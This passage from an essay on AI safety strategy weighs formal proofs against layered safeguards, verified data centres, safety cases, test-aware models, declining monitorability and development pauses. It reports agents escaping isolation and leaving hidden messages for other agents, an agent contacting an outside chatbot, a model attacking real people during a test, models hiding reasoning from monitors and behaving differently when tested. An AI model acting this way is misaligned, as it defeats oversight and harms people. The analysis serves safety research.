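Fox and Sotala put numbers on the choice between a proof and imperfect safeguards. If there was only a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, they preferred a strategy that offered 40% safety and had a 40% chance of success. Multiplying the chance of success by the safety it would bring gives:

- **Proof:** 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10
- **Imperfect safeguards:** 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

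Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many ideas that their inventors gave a 40% chance of working, and that he knew the real chance was zero. If he is right, the second figure is close to zero and the proof is the better choice.

The ranking changes if the second figure falls below 0.10. If the safeguards still have a 40% chance of being ready, they would have to provide less than 25% safety for this to happen. A planner who is unsure whether Yudkowsky is right that the safeguards are worthless can multiply 0.16 by the chance that he is wrong. The two strategies are equal when that chance is 62.5%, so a planner who thinks he is more than 37.5% likely to be right should prefer the proof.

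The proof's figure should also be reduced, because a proof helps only if it is ready before somebody builds a dangerous system without one. Fox and Sotala expected that the Institute would not finish in time. If it had a one in ten chance of doing so, the proof was worth only 0.01, and a planner would have to be about 94% confident that the safeguards were worthless before preferring the proof.

Fox and Sotala also distrusted very confident predictions of failure. They suggested that when people intuitively estimate a 99% chance of disaster, the real figure is more like 70%. That would leave a 30% chance of avoiding disaster with imperfect safeguards, which is still better than 10%.

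Fox and Sotala recommended working on both the proof and the safeguards. If neither project slows the other down, and the safeguards matter only when the proof fails, the combined value is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 0.24. But if the projects share a budget and each has half its original chance of success, the combined value is only about 0.13, which is less than that of the safeguards alone. Working on both therefore makes most sense when different people can work on each. Fox and Sotala thought the Institute might concentrate on theory while the engineers building practical systems developed the safeguards.

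### Do layered safeguards fail together?

In the discussion of the critique, one commenter proposed "many levels of security" in case the proof was wrong, so that one error would not defeat the whole system. Another replied that a machine much smarter than people would almost certainly find a single weakness that defeated every level at once. The first commenter called this "ascribing magical powers" to the machine. Any imperfect defence has some weakness, but the machine still has to find it.

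How much additional layers of protection help depends on how often the layers fail for the same reason. Suppose an AI system faces three layers, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail only 0.1% of the time. If the layers always fail together, the figure is 10%, and the second and third layers add no protection.

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three. The overall chance of failure is then about 1.1%. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower it only to about 1.0%, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to about 0.6%. Once a system has a few layers, engineers gain more by making the layers different from each other than by adding another.

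OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, relies on this kind of layered defence. A Japanese news report on the plan, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers: training models to behave as intended, restricting what they can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring models so that people can step in.

OpenAI's incidents give evidence for both sides of the argument. In the July 2026 escape, the agents got past two separate barriers by using one internal service for distributing software components. They left files there as messages to other agents they were supposed to be isolated from, and they reached the internet through it.

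In September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. This time the isolation failed, but monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company then added blocks at two independent layers.

These agents were not superintelligent, so the incidents can't show how well layers would hold against a machine that was. A third commenter added that several layers can be safer than one and still not be safe enough to justify building a machine with badly designed goals.

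### Verifying the infrastructure

Even if engineers can't prove anything useful about a neural network, they can prove things about the computers that run it, and the project on 123 libraries suggests that AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure.

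One possible use is in data centres that run trained models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the American research institute RAND, proposes centres designed to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. Engineers would divide each centre into separate zones, use devices that let data pass in only one direction, and formally verify the rules for communication between zones.

Suppose a model's weights take up a trillion bytes, and engineers prove that no more than 10,000 bytes a second can leave the building. Even if the model used its entire output to smuggle out a copy of itself, it would need more than three years. But the proof assumes that the engineers modelled every connection out of the building, and the limit doesn't stop harmful advice, which can fit into a few hundred bytes.

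The main drawback is that models in these centres would be less useful. RAND acknowledges that the centres would have limited connections and fixed software. Many customers want agents that browse the web and install new programs, so companies may reserve the strictest centres for their most dangerous models.

National security agencies are also interested in this approach. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) suggests that formal methods could provide "guaranteed boundaries" for AI agents whose behaviour varies between runs. The thermostat's proof set such a boundary around an arbitrary program.

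However, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of more than 20 security leaders in industry, government and civil society, places formal verification of security properties ninth among the ten most important priorities. Sharing information about incidents is second, and controlling what AI agents have permission to do is third. Verification is not among the six most cost-effective priorities.

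One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing AI agents and could benefit from the recommendation on verification. The paper discloses this interest, which would be more likely to raise verification's ranking than lower it. The experts ranked measures for AI security in general, so a planner concerned mainly with superintelligence might rank them differently.

### Verified tools instead of the network

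Tegmark would use powerful AI to make tools, then deploy the tools without the AI. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes two ways to do this:

1. A person writes a specification. An AI writes a tool that meets it, along with a proof, and a simple checker confirms the proof. Tegmark notes that a checker for one formal language takes only 350 lines of Python.
2. If the AI can't write the tool, engineers train a network to do the task, and another AI extracts a verifiable program from it, as MIPS does for simple tasks.

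Engineers still have to contain the AI while it works, and the specification has to rule out any harmful extra behaviour in the tool.

Tegmark expects even a large language model to be easier to rewrite in this way than it looks, because he thinks most of its weights store facts. Engineers could put the facts in a database and verify only the much smaller part that reasons with them.

Separating a model's reasoning from its stored facts would make verification easier, but a proof about the reasoning would not show that the facts are right. A verified program could look up a drug correctly and return a fatal dose because the database contained an error. It is also unclear how much of a model's skill in tasks such as giving tactful advice would fit into either part.

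Tegmark also wants governments to ban general AI that has no quantitative safety bounds, just as they ban the sale of drugs whose rate of side effects nobody has measured. The comparison supports a weaker requirement than proof, because drug companies estimate those rates from trials. Trials may also be less reliable for AI than for drugs, because an AI model may well recognise a test and behave differently.

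### New mechanisms with guarantees

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, hopes to find kinds of guarantee that nobody has thought of yet. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it.

The founders take cryptography as their model. People once invented codes, saw others break them, and patched them. The field changed when researchers defined security exactly and invented methods that met the definition under stated assumptions. In a typical definition, an attacker picks two messages and sees one of them encrypted. The encryption is secure if the attacker can hardly do better than random guessing at identifying which message it was.

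This definition does not depend on what the messages mean or what people want. Friendliness may not have such a simple definition, but narrower goals might. The institute also plans to study impossibility results, which could show researchers when they need to change the goal.

It also covers whether guarantees still hold when engineers combine systems. Suppose one service publishes hospital records without names, and another publishes who visited the hospital and when. Neither alone reveals anyone's illness, but someone who compares them may be able to work it out. General systems increasingly consist of many models and tools, so guarantees for each part may not be enough.

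This research may take too long. RESI says the approach "has to be" fast enough and that even partial results could improve current systems. But the institute had not yet settled its working groups or their leaders, and it would have only a couple of years if Patel's forecast is right. A planner could reasonably fund this research but should not delay other safeguards for it.

### Safety cases that combine evidence

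A safety case can combine a proof with other kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists formal methods as one of seven kinds, alongside experiments, expert judgement and records of use. Suppose a company has to show that a training run will not harm anyone outside its laboratory. The argument could have three parts:

- **The model can't reach the internet.** The evidence is a proof about the network's design, with checks that engineers built it as designed.
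- **If the model does get out, people will stop it in time.** The evidence is a series of drills and the record of past incidents.
- **The model is unlikely to try.** The evidence comes from tests of its behaviour.

The September incident shows why the second part matters. A proof that left out the address look-up system would have been valid, and the agent would still have got through. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but that helps little if people take two and a half hours to give the order.

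OpenAI has not yet produced a proof-based safety case of this kind. In September 2026, it wrote that companies should have to provide structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. According to 日本時事新聞, the November plan divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model can move to the next stage only after a review of the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

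During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for their work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI then has to rely more on the model behaving safely, which is the hardest part of the safety case to support.

Safety cases worked in older industries partly because the product stayed much the same after approval. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that AI is different because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may update a model without telling the companies that use it. Evaluators also often lack a reliable standard of comparison. For example, they may show that an AI makes no more mistakes than the people it replaces, even though nobody established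 that those people did the work safely.

OpenAI met the first of these problems with a model it had trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour.

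### What tests show when a model suspects a test

Tests are even less informative if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that in this situation no finite set of tests can establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended.

The proof compares a model that always behaves well with one that behaves well only when something suggests it is being tested. If the second model recognises every test, both models produce the same results with the same probabilities, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart, however many tests of this kind people run.

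A model that sometimes fails to recognise a test is easier to catch than one that always recognises them. If a model recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves whenever it doesn't detect one, 300 independent tests would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. If it misbehaves on only one in a thousand of those occasions, the chance falls to about 0.3%. A cautious model could also behave well whenever it detected the slightest sign of a test.

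Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained a small language model to comply perfectly when its input clearly signalled an evaluation, but to behave differently when the same purpose was only implied. The experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it arises by itself.

By December 2026, models' ability to detect safety tests was a practical problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Making a test's tools and data more realistic should help, because inconsistencies can reveal that it is a test.

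A bad test result can still be informative when the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

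Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspects a test. Tests can still find particular faults, measure how a model responds to known tricks and show how it behaves under the conditions tested. Santos-Grueiro accepts these uses and objects only to treating a pass as proof of what the model would do elsewhere.

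Monitoring a model in real use avoids part of this problem, but it is also getting harder, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

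One of those properties is that models write down their reasoning, where a monitor can read it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Newer models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Models also sometimes behaved differently when they were monitored.

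AISI also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

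The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so monitoring is still worth having. But a model that reasons silently and recognises tests could weaken both monitoring and testing. Its written reasoning would not reveal a plan to a monitor, and its good test results would not show that it had no such plan. Both safeguards could then fail because the model had become more capable, and more tests of the same kind could not fix this.

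### Limits and pauses

If safeguards become less reliable as models become more capable, one response is to stop making models more capable. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) calls for governments to act aggressively. It argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will probably pursue goals, that present methods will probably give it the wrong ones, and that those goals would be lethal. It concludes that the expected result of building a superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction.

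Their case depends heavily on the last two steps. AISI's July incident shows that a leading model can act against its developers' wishes, but not that a superintelligence would very probably have lethal goals. However, a planner can favour a limit without expecting extinction, because even a much smaller chance of it could justify waiting.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI development to continue within limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they propose that companies agree how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They believe that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding, so a proof that its goals were good would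 not be enough for them.

One proposal is to measure a model's ability by perplexity, which is lower the better the model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the geometric mean is one quarter, and the perplexity is its inverse, four. But a model can become more dangerous without predicting text any better, for example when engineers give it new tools.

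*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Two days later, AISI reported that monitoring was getting harder, so the limit might have to be close to the ability of existing models.

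Altman and Brockman want shared limits so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and they write that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had already asked for mandatory national rules. Writing for the company, Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that safety should come first if AI developers can't meet certain standards without slowing down. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* questions whether rival companies and governments can reach an agreement before competition makes it too difficult.

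Companies can also slow down on their own. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays give researchers some time, but probably far less than they would need to develop a new theory of safety.

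How long a pause should last depends on how fast safety improves and how many developers take part. Suppose that building a superintelligence now would carry a 20% risk of disaster, that each year of research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, and that each year of the pause carries a 1% chance that someone ignores it and causes a disaster. The total risk is then lowest after a pause of eight years. If the yearly chance is 2%, the best pause lasts only two years. On these assumptions, good enforcement makes a long pause worthwhile. If safety research makes no progress during the pause, pausing only adds risk unless people are prepared never to build the machine.
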